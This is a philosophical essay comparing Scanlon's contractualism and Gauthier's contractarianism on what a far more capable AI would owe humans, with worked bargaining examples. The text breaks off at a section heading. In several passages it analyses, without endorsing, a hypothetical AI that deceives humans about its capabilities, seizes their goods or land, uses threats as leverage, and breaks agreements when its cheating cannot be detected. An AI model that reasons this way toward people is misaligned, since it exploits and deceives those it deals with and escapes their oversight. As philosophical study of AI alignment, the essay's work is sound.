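# What Contractualism and Contractarianism Say a Far More Powerful Artificial Agent Would Owe Humans

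## Two ideas of morality as agreement, and the case of a much stronger party

Contractualism and contractarianism are two families of moral theory that base obligation on agreement. They grew out of the social contract tradition, in which Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant explained a government's authority by the consent of the people living under it. Both families hold that a moral rule binds people because they would agree to it under suitable conditions. Few philosophers think such an agreement ever took place. Hume objected that people are not bound by their ancestors' consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls this objection decisive. Most later writers treat the contract as a thought experiment for finding out what people have reason to accept.

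The people in the thought experiment are usually humans who need and can hurt one another. Suppose instead that one party is an artificial agent far more capable than any human institution. It gains nothing from human help, doesn't need to fear human attack, and can hide its intentions whenever it likes. Whether such an agent would owe humans anything, and whether it would have any reason to fulfill that obligation, depends a good deal on which of the two theories is accepted.

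### The two theories

Philosophers sometimes use "contractualism" for the whole family. In the narrower sense now common, it names the view of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. He first presented the view in "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", his chapter in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, and developed it at length in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*, Cohen (2015) gives the example of lying and stealing, which are wrong because people can reasonably reject any principle that permits them. The parties to Scanlon's imagined agreement know who they are and what they want. They seek agreement because they all wish, to the same degree, to find principles that others with the same wish could not reasonably reject.

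Contractualism is the Kantian theory of the two, because it begins from respect for persons as beings who can weigh reasons. Kant required people to treat one another always as ends and never as mere means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* presents Scanlon's test as an interpretation of that requirement, on which treating someone as an end means acting on principles that she could not reasonably reject. Scanlon is less ambitious than Kant in one respect, because he does not claim that anyone can demonstrate what is reasonable to a person who stands outside morality altogether. This limit matters for an agent that has no interest in being reasonable. John Rawls, the best-known modern contract theorist, also belongs on the Kantian side, but he sought principles for the institutions of a liberal society. His parties choose those principles behind a "veil of ignorance",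 without knowing who in that society they will be.

Contractarianism is the view that moral constraints are those self-interested agents would accept because each gains by them. It comes from Hobbes, who imagined people without any shared authority living in such fear of one another that they would submit to a sovereign to escape it. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1986) gave the view its fullest modern statement, arguing that moral principles are principles of rational choice, which a person could arrive at without already caring about morality. His argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two shepherds agree to take turns guarding their flocks at night. Each would do best by sleeping through his own watch while the other stays awake for his. So both sleep, and both lose sheep that they would have kept had they honoured the deal. A constraint that holds both to the agreement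 leaves each better off by his own standards, and for Gauthier that benefit is the constraint's entire justification. This appeal to self-interest is why the view is called "Hobbesian". To keep his premises minimal, Gauthier supposes for the argument that the parties take no interest in one another's interests, though he need not believe that real people are like that.

Both theories give agreement a central place, but they give it different roles. At the end of his chapter in Sen and Williams, Scanlon contrasted his view with the idea that morality is a device for mutual protection. On that idea, people want protection, and agreement is the way to get it. On Scanlon's view, the desire for protection affects what people could reasonably agree to, and so affects the content of morality, but the aim is to live on terms that one can justify to others.

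The difference shows most clearly in how each theory treats a weak negotiating position. Scanlon specifies that the imagined agreement must be unforced, which rules out both coercion and making someone accept a principle merely because the others can hold out longer for better terms. He can stipulate this because he was looking for a fair agreement from the start. Contractarians can't assume a norm of fairness beforehand, because all moral norms are supposed to come out of the agreement. They have to argue that fair starting terms are in the parties' own interest, for instance because people who accept a deal under threat will not stick to it. Rawls described the result if that argument fails as "to each according to his threat advantage".

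### Universal in two senses

Scanlon's and Gauthier's theories are both universal, but in different senses. Scanlon addresses everyone who can give and take reasons. For him, moral status rests on the capacity for rational moral agency, which persons have everywhere, so his principles aren't limited to members of one society or to trading partners. Gauthier addresses every agent with interests to advance. *Morals by agreement* describes morality as the object of a universal agreement, which requires each party to have something to gain but doesn't require the parties to share any values.

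This second kind of universality is a large part of contractarianism's appeal for thinking about artificial agents. Such an agent might not care about people, and its goals might be ones that no human would recognise as worthwhile, but it would still have a reason to accept a constraint if doing so advanced those goals.

But the agents to whom a moral theory gives reasons may not be the same as the beings its rules protect. A contractarian can offer a reason to anything with goals and still leave many beings outside the agreement, because it is rational for the parties to include only those who can give something back. Scanlon, by contrast, extends protection to some beings that cannot agree to anything. He allows a trustee to consider what it would be reasonable to reject on their behalf, provided, among other conditions, that things can go better or worse for them in a way comparable to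 how they go for us. In principle, then, both theories could give reasons to an artificial agent while only Scanlon's protected humans.

### What "far stronger" means

A power asymmetry is a relation in which one party can greatly affect the other, while the other can do little to help, harm or detect it in return. In the extreme case the weaker party has three separate incapacities:

- It cannot benefit the stronger party. Nothing it does or makes leaves the stronger party better off, by that party's own goals, than it would be if the weaker party did not exist.
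- It cannot harm the stronger party. Nothing it does leaves the stronger party worse off than in that same case. (Going on strike is the withdrawal of a benefit and does not count as harm in this sense.)
- It cannot tell whether the stronger party is honest. Its guesses about whether the stronger party means to keep its word are no better than chance.

Any of these can hold without the others. Humans who run the power stations on which an AI system depends can benefit it even if they have no means of attack and no idea what it is planning. A group with nothing useful to offer might still be able to wreck a data centre. People who can neither benefit nor harm an AI system could still have excellent tools for reading its intentions. All three come in degrees and could change over time as an agent became less dependent on human labour.

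Contractarian results depend on whether humans are unable to harm the agent, unable to benefit it, or both. Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, gives two motives for accepting morality: people are vulnerable to one another's depredations, and they can all gain from cooperating. An agent lacks the first motive if humans cannot harm it, and the second if they cannot benefit it. Either motive might be enough on its own. According to the entry, a party to the contract must be able to contribute to what cooperation produces, or at least to threaten to disrupt it. Humans are therefore excluded only if they can do neither. If they are useless to an AI system but dangerous to it, or useful but harmless, they still have something to bargain with.

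If humans cannot detect a powerful agent's dishonesty, it may have reason to make deals with them but little reason to keep its word. Even when a deal would leave both sides better off, the agent may do better still by breaking it after collecting its share. Gauthier answers that an agent with a settled disposition to keep its agreements gets offers that a cheat does not. But this requires other people to have some idea which sort of agent they are facing. If humans can never tell, they must treat honest and dishonest agents alike, and honesty gets the agent no better offers. So the claim that some future system is "vastly more powerful than us" settles very little for a contractarian, who has to know in what way it is more powerful.

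On Scanlon's view, it matters much less whether humans can help or hurt the agent. He finds it extremely implausible that morality covers only those who can confer some reciprocal benefit. Lacking that capacity may alter the duties others have towards a being, but it does not put the being outside morality. Undetectable dishonesty matters more to him because the imagined agreement must be informed as well as unforced, and he intends this to rule out agreement based on false beliefs about the consequences of actions. If a powerful agent gets people to agree by misleading them about what will happen, their agreement does not show that its actions are justifiable to them.

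### Standing, content and compliance

People arguing about what an AI system would owe humans often conflate three questions. The first is who has standing, meaning to whom the agent has obligations. This is different from whom those obligations concern, since someone who promises a friend to feed her cat has a duty that concerns the cat but is owed to the friend. The second is what the agent owes those who have standing, which could be to leave them alone, to rescue them, or to give them a share of what it produces. The third is what reason the agent has to comply. A person can agree that she owes a stranger something, and exactly how much, and still ask why she should fulfill the obligation.

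For a contractarian, the answers all depend on mutual advantage. Humans have standing if they are worth dealing with, the terms reflect what each side brings to the deal, and the agent complies because doing so is in its interest. The theory is simple, but it protects the weaker side only while that side can help or harm the agent. If humans lose that ability, they lose their standing altogether rather than just getting worse terms, and the agent no longer has a reason to comply.

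Scanlon's answer on compliance is separate from his answers on standing and content. Standing depends on whether it makes sense to justify oneself to a being, and content depends on how different people's objections to a principle compare. Neither of these refers to power. To explain compliance, he appealed in 1982 to a desire to be able to justify one's actions to others, and in the later book to the value of living in a relation of mutual recognition with them. He thinks the desire is strong in most people but does not claim that it is universal or natural, and he thinks moral education cultivates it. The assumption that everyone shares it describes only the imagined agreement, "not the world to which moral principles are to apply". An artificial agent might therefore owe humans a great deal by Scanlon's test even if nothing in its makeup moved it to care.

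Contractarianism offers even an agent that is indifferent to people a reason to comply, but that reason weakens as the agent needs them less. Under contractualism, the agent remains obligated however great the imbalance of power, but there is no assurance that it will care about its obligation.

### Risse's comparison

In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, the Harvard political philosopher Mathias Risse made an early attempt to compare several of these traditions as they apply to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans (Risse 2018; journal version in *Human Rights Quarterly*, Risse 2019). Under the heading "the morality of pure intelligence", he asks what values such a machine would have if its intelligence alone determined them.

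Risse begins with the dispute between Hume and Kant. If Hume was right that reason does nothing to determine values, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. Writers on AI call this the orthogonality thesis. If Kant was right, an intelligent being that violates other rational beings contradicts itself. Whatever it values has value only because rational beings choose it, so it must value the capacity to choose, which humans also have. A superintelligence might then be a model of ethical conduct, and humans would have nothing to worry about. Risse thinks humans would arguably be rational enough for this argument to protect them, but he is less sure of the argument itself, which many able philosophers reject.

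Risse turns to Hobbes to get some morality without deriving it from reason alone. In the state of nature, each individual may strike first because he cannot be sure that the others are peaceful, and all of them have grounds to want a common authority. Risse supposes that several superintelligences might face one another in this way and end up under shared rules, but a single superintelligence, or a closely linked group of them, would not. Even where the reasoning works, he finds it unclear whether the machines' arrangement would do humans any good. He considers only a contract among machines, not one between machines and humans. The three incapacities matter in the second case, because the motive to seek terms in a state of nature is fear of the other side, and humans may give the machine nothing to fear. Elsewhere in the essay, he warns against taking comfort from the off switch, because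 future machines may be networked in ways that make them hard to turn off.

Risse also uses Scanlon differently from most contract theorists. He does not discuss reasonable rejection, and draws instead on Scanlon's idea that there are appropriate ways of responding to things of value. He suggests that a superintelligence might respond appropriately to the astounding abilities of the human brain, but acknowledges that animals also have remarkable capacities and humans have mostly exploited them. He hopes that a superintelligence would do better than its makers, and concludes that we cannot know but need not be pessimistic. The animal record seems weightier than this hope, since it is the one actual case of a far stronger party noticing the capacities of weaker ones, and Risse gives no argument that greater intelligence brings greater respect.

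So the comparison ends without a verdict, and it deals almost entirely with compliance, meaning what a superintelligence could be expected to do. *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* says far less about what the machine would owe. A follow-up article, *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019), which reuses parts of Risse's discussion, asks that question and also asks what humans would owe superintelligent machines. Risse's practical response to the uncertainty is to work on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals give weight to what humans want or need, well before anyone has to find out what pure intelligence would value.

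### What kind of agent

Either theory applies only if the artificial agent acts on goals and can follow reasons, meaning it can recognise considerations for and against an action and adjust what it does. The arguments do not require settling whether the agent is conscious. Risse also leaves that question open, and points out that a system without consciousness could still own property and be held legally responsible for crimes, as corporations can.

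In his 1982 chapter, Scanlon requires that the being to whom one justifies oneself be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that being. Humans plainly meet this condition, so their claims against the agent do not depend on whether the agent is conscious. The condition would count against a non-conscious machine that made claims of its own. *Artificial Persons* (2026) contests such exclusions within Rawls's political theory. Rawls attributes two moral powers to citizens, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. The paper challenges opponents to explain what sentience would add to an agent that could already exercise both in deliberation and conduct. Some philosophers will reply that nothing without experience can have obligations. Even they can accept the contractarian results as predictions about how a goal-directed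 system would behave, because a threat or an offer can change what such a system does whether or not it feels anything.

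## How Gauthier's bargain divides the gains when one side is far stronger

A contractarian who thinks a powerful AI system has reason to bargain with humans must still say on what terms. Gauthier's procedure is precise enough to calculate the terms numerically. They depend on how much the two sides gain by working together and on what each would have without cooperating. Most of the difficulty is in determining what each would have without cooperating, particularly when one party built the other.

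### Claims and concessions

Unlike Rawls's parties, Gauthier's self-interested bargainers know who they are and what they can do. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, sets out three further assumptions. The bargainers are equally rational, so none expects another to accept what she would refuse in the same position. They all want the benefits of cooperation. They also know one another's preferences, so nobody can bluff.

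The parties bargain over the cooperative surplus, the amount by which their joint output exceeds what they bring to the bargain. Gauthier calls what they bring the initial bargaining position, and each party keeps her part of it whatever the outcome.

The bargain has two stages. First, each party makes a claim, which is the most she could get from cooperation without leaving anyone else worse off than in the initial position. She can't claim more than that, because the others would walk away, and she can't claim any of a surplus she hasn't helped to create. The claims normally add up to more than there is to share, so in the second stage the parties make concessions. Gauthier wants to compare these concessions without having to judge whether a unit of benefit matters more to one party than to another. He therefore measures each concession as a fraction of the most that the party could concede:

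relative concession = (claim − outcome) ÷ (claim − initial position)

A party's relative concession ranges from 0, if she gets her whole claim, to 1, if she gains nothing from the deal. The scale on which she measures benefit doesn't matter, because it affects the top and bottom of the fraction alike. Gauthier's principle of *minimax relative concession* selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. His reasoning follows the economist Frederik Zeuthen's rule that the party facing the smaller relative concession must give way.

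The principle has had several names. Braybrooke (1982), in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, discussed an early version called "maximin relative advantage". In the 1986 book, Gauthier shows that minimax relative concession is equivalent to "maximin relative benefit", which makes the smallest gain, measured as a proportion of the gain claimed, as large as possible. In "Twenty-Five On", his 2013 article in *Ethics*, he calls it "maximin proportionate gain". The arithmetic stays the same, but his account of rationality had changed by then. Gauthier (2013), in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, argues that rational agents cooperate to reach an optimal outcome, one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, instead of each seeking the best reply to the others.

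### An AI system and humans at the table

Suppose an AI system working alone produces 60 units of something both sides want. Humans alone produce 10, and the two together produce 100. Suppose also that units can pass freely between them and that each side values every extra unit as much as the last. (Economists call this transferable utility.)

The surplus is 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. The AI claims 90, which is everything except the 10 that humans could make without it. The humans claim 40. If the AI ends up with *x*, its relative concession is (90 − *x*)/30 and the humans' is (*x* − 60)/30. The larger concession is smallest when the two are equal, at *x* = 75. So the AI gets 75 and the humans get 25, and each side concedes half of what it hoped to gain.

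Under these assumptions, two parties always split the surplus equally, so other cases are easy to work out. Joint output is 100 in all of them.

| Case | AI without a deal | Humans without a deal | Surplus | AI with a deal | Humans with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes 60 alone | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| AI makes 89 alone | 89 | 10 | 1 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
| AI makes 90 alone | 90 | 10 | 0 | nothing to gain | nothing to gain |
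| AI makes 60 alone and seizes the humans' 10 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 85 | 15 |

When the AI's solo output rises from 60 to 89, the humans are as skilled and productive as before, but they receive much less because the AI gains less from cooperating with them. When its solo output reaches 90, it gains nothing from cooperating.

The harm to humans comes from the shrinking surplus, though, not from the AI's strength itself. If an AI makes 1,000 alone and 1,040 with human help, the surplus is also 30, and the humans still end up with 25, about 2 per cent of the total. Gauthier would nevertheless regard this division as fair, because both sides get the same fraction of what they could have gained. Forecasts of how capable AI systems will become therefore matter less to a contractarian than forecasts of whether people will still add anything to what those systems produce.

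The equal split also depends on both sides being able to use any amount. Suppose, in the first case, that humans have no use for more than 20 units. Their claim falls from 40 to 20, so the most they can gain is 10, while the AI can still gain 30. Under the principle, the humans now get 17.5 and the AI gets 82.5, so each receives three quarters of its possible gain. (With two parties, economists call this the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.) The humans get less because their wants are modest, and they don't even get the full 20 they could use. An agent with a limitless goal, such as making paperclips, does better in this bargain than one that can be satisfied.

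Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier treats all parties as needing cooperation equally, when some may have much more to lose. In the first case, each side misses out on 15 if the negotiation fails. That is a quarter of what the AI makes alone, but one and a half times what the humans make alone. In most real negotiations the AI could hold out for better terms. Gauthier's bargainers don't, because he assumes they are all equally willing to concede. Uzan-Milofsky argues that this amounts to giving them equal bargaining power, and so assumes the moral standard that the theory was supposed to derive.

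The assumption of full information is even harder to accept if humans can't tell when the AI is deceiving them. Suppose it makes 60 alone but convinces them that it makes 80. The surplus appears to be only 10, and an equal split of it gives the AI 85 and the humans 15. They accept, since they would make only 10 alone. They lose as much as they would have if the AI had seized their 10 before the talks began. Undetectable dishonesty can therefore hurt humans even when the AI keeps every agreement it makes.

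### The Lockean proviso

The seizure in the last row of the table raises the AI's share from 75 to 85 without increasing joint output. It changes the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, from 60 for the AI and 10 for the humans to 70 and 0. The AI therefore gains 10 units at the humans' expense if it may count the seized goods as part of its starting position.

Gauthier considers two starting positions that would favour the AI and rejects both. The economist James Buchanan begins from what the parties would end up with if each acted independently, including anything they had seized. The game theorist John Harsanyi begins from the *threat point*, where each side does whatever would most improve its terms, even at a loss to itself. If the AI could destroy the humans' 10 by giving up 5 of its own, the threat point would be 55 for the AI and 0 for the humans.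 An equal split of the surplus would give the AI 77.5 and the humans 22.5. The AI gains nothing from the destruction itself, so it would only threaten this to get a better deal.

Gauthier's alternative is the Lockean proviso. Locke held that people may take unowned things if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick read this as a requirement that taking things not make others worse off. Gauthier extends it from property to conduct in general, so that no one may improve their own position through interaction that worsens another's. He measures both changes against what each party could expect if the other were absent. If the AI seizes the humans' 10, it leaves them with 0 when they would have had 10 without it, and raises itself from 60 to 70. This violates the proviso, so the bargain has to start from 60 and 10.

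Someone violates Gauthier's proviso only if he makes himself better off through an interaction that makes another person worse off, so the proviso permits a good deal of harm. Gauthier imagines people fishing along a river. Someone upstream who dumps waste that kills fish downstream does not violate the proviso, as long as he has no other dealings with the people there. Hubin and Lambeth (1988) explain in *Providing for Rights* that he is no better off than he would be if nobody lived downstream, so he isn't taking advantage of anyone. An AI whose factories poisoned farmland could offer the same defence.

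The proviso also permits an agent to make others worse off when that is the only way to avoid becoming worse off itself. According to Torek, Gauthier then requires the agent to keep the other party's loss as small as possible. Hubin and Lambeth still consider the rule too weak, because it lets an agent impose an enormous loss on others to avoid a slight loss of its own.

*Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) recounts how Gauthier uses the proviso to derive rights. If the others were absent, each person could use her own body and mind but not theirs. Forcing them to work for her therefore makes her better off and them worse off. From this Gauthier derives a right to one's own powers, then a right to compensation when others take the fruits of one's labour, and finally rights to land and goods where exclusive ownership benefits everyone.

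All of these rights are in place before the bargaining begins. Lehning thinks this fits poorly with a theory of morals by agreement, and would prefer an earlier agreement to settle what each party may bring to the bargain. But the parties to that earlier agreement would need a starting position too. If the AI could use its power to seize the humans' 10 as leverage in negotiating it, the same problem would recur.

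### Why a strong agent would accept it

Gauthier defends the proviso partly because deals made under threat are unstable. Svejda (2010), in *Irrelevance and Evaluation*, gives the example of someone whose only options are slavery and abject poverty, and who has no reason to bargain on those terms. In the table, humans might accept 15 because the AI has been taking their 10. If it stops, they can make 10 on their own again and have no reason to settle for less than 25. The AI would have to keep up the threat to hold them to the deal.

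Gauthier adds that rational people would practise *narrow compliance*, keeping only agreements that are both fair and advantageous. Nobody would then cooperate with a predator. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in how Gauthier defines narrow compliance, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, offers an amendment to fix it.

Gauthier also argues for the proviso from impartiality. He imagines an ideal actor who wants to do as well as possible for herself but doesn't know which person in society she is. She would forbid people to benefit themselves by making others worse off, because she might be one of those others. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier describes the proviso as the weakest constraint that keeps interaction mutually advantageous as far as possible, and the strongest that leaves individuals free to advance their own interests. This argument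 may show that the proviso is fair, but it gives a powerful AI little reason to accept it, since the AI knows which party it is.

So the case for an AI accepting the proviso depends on its need for willing partners. If humans refuse to work with an agent that has robbed them, then in the first case in the table the AI gets 75 by respecting the proviso and making a deal, but only 70 by seizing the humans' 10 and working alone.

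This changes as the AI grows more independent. If it makes 80 alone and joint output is still 100, the surplus is 10 and a fair deal gives it 85. Seizing the humans' 10 gives it 90. The turning point comes at a solo output of 70, where half the surplus equals what the AI could seize. Between 70 and 90, cooperation would benefit both sides, but the AI does better by robbing the humans than by dealing with them fairly. If seizure used up resources, so that the AI gained only 5 from it, the turning point would rise to 80. Humans who want the proviso to protect them can therefore make themselves more useful or make their property harder to take.

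Even below the turning point, the argument depends on the humans refusing to give way. The AI could seize the 10, offer the humans 15 and wait for them to agree. The humans could commit in advance to refusing any deal that reflects the seizure, but the AI could equally commit to refusing any deal that doesn't. Whichever side commits first, and convincingly, has the advantage. It is hard to see why self-interest alone would make the humans' commitment rational rather than the AI's. Either side would rather have a poor deal than none, so each has some reason to give way if it believes the other won't.

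Gauthier argues that a rational opponent wouldn't believe a threat, because carrying it out would hurt the party who made it. But he also holds that rational agents can adopt dispositions that require them to act against their immediate interests, as a constrained maximizer does when it keeps a promise it would gain by breaking. An agent that can bind itself to keep promises can presumably also bind itself to carry out threats.

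Perhaps Gauthier's best reply is that the two commitments are not alike. If seizures improved people's bargaining positions, everyone would have a reason to spend resources on taking things and guarding them before bargaining began. Agents who refuse to recognise gains from seizure avoid this waste, and all of them can endorse the policy. Gauthier's assumption of equal rationality supports this, because the AI can't expect humans to accept a rule that it would reject if they could do the seizing. The reply is persuasive among parties of roughly equal strength, and it might also persuade an AI that expected to meet a stronger one some day. But an AI certain of its superiority has much less to gain from the policy, because humans can take nothing from it and it needn't spend anything on guarding against them.

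Gauthier concedes that differences in technology undermine the equal rationality on which both impartial morality and his argument for the proviso depend. He counts better technology as a kind of superior rationality because it makes an agent more effective at achieving its ends. He therefore distinguishes complying with fair terms from *acquiescing* in unfair ones, which can be sensible when the weaker side has no better option. If the AI makes 80 alone and has seized the humans' 10, it starts from 90 and they start from 0. If the humans acquiesce, they get 5, half of the remaining surplus of 10. If they insist on their fair share of 15, they would probably end up with nothing. Taking the 5 is prudent, but on Gauthier's principles the humans have no duty of justice to be content with it.

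### The baseline for an agent that humans made

So far the 60 that the AI makes alone has been a given. But the proviso compares each party's position with what it would have in the other's absence, and Hubin and Lambeth ask how long an absence this means. They consider a father who sexually abuses his daughter. If the comparison is with a world in which he never existed, she wouldn't exist either, and he could harm her very badly before he counted as making her worse off. If he is absent only for the moment, the test seems too strict, because it could rule out winning a fair competition. The loser would often have done better had the winner been away that day, and the winner may benefit by enjoying the victory.

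An AI system that humans built is in the position of the child. It wouldn't exist if humans had never existed, so the natural figure for its solo output is zero, if a figure makes sense at all. Starting from 0 for the AI and 10 for humans, the surplus is 90, and an equal split gives the AI 45 and humans 55. If its solo output is instead what it would make if humans disappeared tomorrow and left their power stations and chip factories running, the AI starts from 60, and the split is 75 and 25. An intermediate baseline counts the AI's own skills but not the human-built equipment it runs on. If that equipment accounts for 30 of its 60 units, the parties start from 30 and 10 and end with 60 and 40.

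Gauthier's treatment of people counts against setting the AI's baseline at zero. Every human owes her existence to her parents, yet he lets adults bring their full abilities to the bargain without deducting that debt. His definition of a basic endowment points towards the middle figure. As Lehning reports it, a person's basic endowment is what she can use and nobody else could use if she were absent. Human skills meet this definition, and an AI's skills arguably do too. The chips do not, because humans could use them if the AI were gone. But this reading helps humans only while the AI depends on their equipment. An AI that had built its own factories and power stations, and had paid for any human goods it used to do so, could bring those facilities to the bargain too.

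What humans would have without the AI can also shift. If nobody had ever built it, they would make 10. If it vanished after people had relied on it for decades and forgotten how to run farms and hospitals without it, they might make only 4. If sudden disappearance is the baseline, the AI could push them down to 4 without counting as having made them worse off. A baseline in which the AI was never built protects the people who were alive before it much better. It does less for later generations, because many people born into a world the AI had reshaped would never have existed without it, which puts them in the same position as the daughter.

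Rival AI systems add a further complication. Hubin and Lambeth describe a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise belong to someone crueller. By Gauthier's measure, he does not make them worse off, because they would suffer more without him. An AI that took people's property could likewise claim that a competitor's system would have taken more. With several companies developing powerful systems at the same time, that claim might sometimes be true.

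The proviso gives its most troubling result when the AI takes land. So far, the humans have produced their 10 by their own work, so it wouldn't exist without them. Suppose instead that the 10 comes from fertile land, which the AI would use to reach a total of 70 if no humans were there. If the AI drives the humans off and takes the land, it only reaches the 70 it would have had in their absence. It has made them worse off without bettering its own position in Gauthier's sense, so the proviso permits the seizure. The proviso may therefore forbid the AI to take the humans' harvest but allow it to take their field.

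The humans would also have had the land without the AI, but that doesn't make the seizure a violation. They could argue more effectively that without humans the AI would never have existed to use any land. On that baseline, the AI betters its own position by taking the land, so the proviso forbids it. The choice of baseline for a created agent therefore determines who may keep the land as well as how the parties divide the surplus.

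Gauthier argues separately for property in land, on the grounds that exclusive ownership gives people the security to use land more productively, after which they can specialise and trade, and everyone gains. An AI that buys nothing from human farmers gains nothing from their owning the land, so this argument doesn't give the farmers exclusive title against the AI.

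## Why a strong agent would keep its agreements

Fair terms do humans little good if the AI keeps them only until it has collected its share. Hobbes takes up this problem in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he answers a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that others call it unjust to break them, but he asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would serve him better.

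### Hobbes's answer

Hobbes relies partly on force to explain why people keep their agreements. He holds that covenants become valid only with a civil power "sufficient to compel men to keep them". An AI more capable than any human institution has no such power above it, so humans who deal with it can't rely on enforcement.

He also argues that cheating is a bad gamble, even when the other party has already done its part. In a state of war nobody is strong enough to survive alone, so everyone needs confederates. Someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat his confederates can join a group only if its members misjudge him, and he can't count on their mistakes. Even if he gets away with it, his choice was unreasonable because he succeeded only by luck.

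Hobbes's argument assumes that a cheat needs allies and can't reliably predict when he will fool them. An AI that runs its own factories might not need human allies, and one that understands people well enough might know exactly whom it can fool. That skill would undermine the argument even while the AI still depended on people, because it could cheat them without their noticing and keep receiving their help.

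### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

Gauthier keeps Hobbes's idea that cheats lose partners, but he applies it to dispositions instead of single acts. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) traces his argument from Hobbes's Foole to a distinction between two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximizer is disposed to keep fair and beneficial agreements with others who share that disposition, even when it would gain by breaking them.

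As Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, a constrained maximizer does her part in a joint plan only if she has enough assurance that the others will do theirs, and only if the result comes close enough to what rational bargainers would have agreed to. When she expects a partner to cheat, she looks after her own interests, as a straightforward maximizer would.

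Whether a constrained maximizer benefits from her disposition depends on how well others can detect it. She does best when everyone's disposition is obvious, while cheats do best when everyone's is hidden. Gauthier thinks real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty.

### The condition for constraint to pay

Gauthier works out how much translucency is enough. He gives the value 1 to cheating a partner who cooperates, and 0 to cooperating with a partner who cheats. Mutual cooperation is worth *u''* and non-cooperation is worth *u'*, where *u''* is the larger and both lie between 0 and 1. Three more quantities describe the population:

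- *r* is the share of its members who are constrained maximizers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will take it for one of her own kind and get cheated.

Everyone can expect at least the non-cooperative payoff *u'*, apart from gains and losses that depend on whom they meet. A constrained maximizer gains *u'' − u'* when she cooperates with another of her kind, and loses *u'* when a cheat exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains *1 − u'* whenever it exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

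constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

straightforward: u' + rq(1 − u')

The first is larger than the second only if

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

The left side measures how much more often honest agents find each other than cheats fool them. The first term on the right compares what an agent can gain by cheating with what it can gain by cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting a cheat and shrinks as constrained maximizers become more common.

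If non-cooperation is worth 1/3 and cooperation 2/3, the right side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*. When half the population is constrained, *p* must therefore be more than three times *q* for constrained maximizers to do better. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.42 and a straightforward maximizer about 0.37. If *q* rises to 0.3, the constrained maximizer's expectation drops to 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer's rises to 0.43.

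The right side is always greater than 1. Cooperation is worth less than successful cheating, so *u'' − u'* is smaller than *1 − u'* and the first term alone is greater than 1. When detection is no better than chance, a cheat is taken for a constrained maximizer as often as a real one is, and *p* is no greater than *q*. Constraint is then never the better strategy, however much there is to gain from cooperation and however many honest partners are available.

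The required ratio also depends heavily on what cooperation is worth:

| Non-cooperation | Cooperation | Required p/q if 90% are constrained | If 50% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.1 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 56 | 100 | 500 |

In the bottom row, the parties gain almost nothing by cooperating, and honesty benefits them only if cheating hardly ever succeeds. An AI approaches that row as it becomes able to do without people, which both reduces what humans can bargain for and weakens the AI's reason to deliver even that.

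In a passage Sugden quotes, Gauthier accepts that constrained maximization would not benefit an agent in "a world of Fooles", but he thinks that most people live among reasonably just neighbours whom they can read well enough. Sugden sees some tension here, because Gauthier supports a conclusion about perfectly rational actors with informal observations about real ones. The tension is worse for an AI, because how readily people blush or hesitate is not evidence of how readily a machine reveals its intentions.

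In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) repairs parts of Gauthier's model but rejects its conclusion. One repair allows for accidental exploitation, which can happen when only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other. His main objection is that Gauthier's agent picks her disposition while everyone else's stays fixed, so the argument may apply only to a single chooser entering a population of simple rule-followers, not to a society of rational choosers. That is a serious fault in a general theory of morality, but it matters less for one AI deciding how to deal with humans whose habits of trust have already formed, because such an AI may be close to the single chooser for whom the argument works.

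### When only one side can read the other

The condition treats everyone as equally easy to read, so it needs extending before it can cover an AI that reads humans well and that humans can't read. Suppose, to take the extreme case, that the AI reads people perfectly. It never cooperates with a human who would cheat it, so the second term on the right disappears. What remains is how humans respond to the AI. Let *h* be the chance that an honest human trusts a constrained AI, and *f* the chance that the same human trusts a cheating one. Constraint pays the AI only if

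h/f > (1 − u')/(u'' − u')

where the payoffs are now the AI's own. With non-cooperation at 1/3 and cooperation at 2/3, humans must be more than twice as likely to trust the honest AI as the dishonest one. The AI's skill at reading people thus lowers the bar, because honesty no longer exposes it to human cheats. But the right side is still greater than 1. If people can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, *h* equals *f*, and honesty doesn't pay.

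An AI gains from honesty only if people trust AIs that would keep their agreements and don't trust those that would betray them. If people trust every AI, an honest one receives the value of cooperation, while a cheat receives the full value of 1. If they trust none, both receive the non-cooperative payoff. Better tools for inspecting AI systems would therefore warn people about dishonest ones and also give an indifferent AI a reason to be honest.

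### Having a disposition and acting on it

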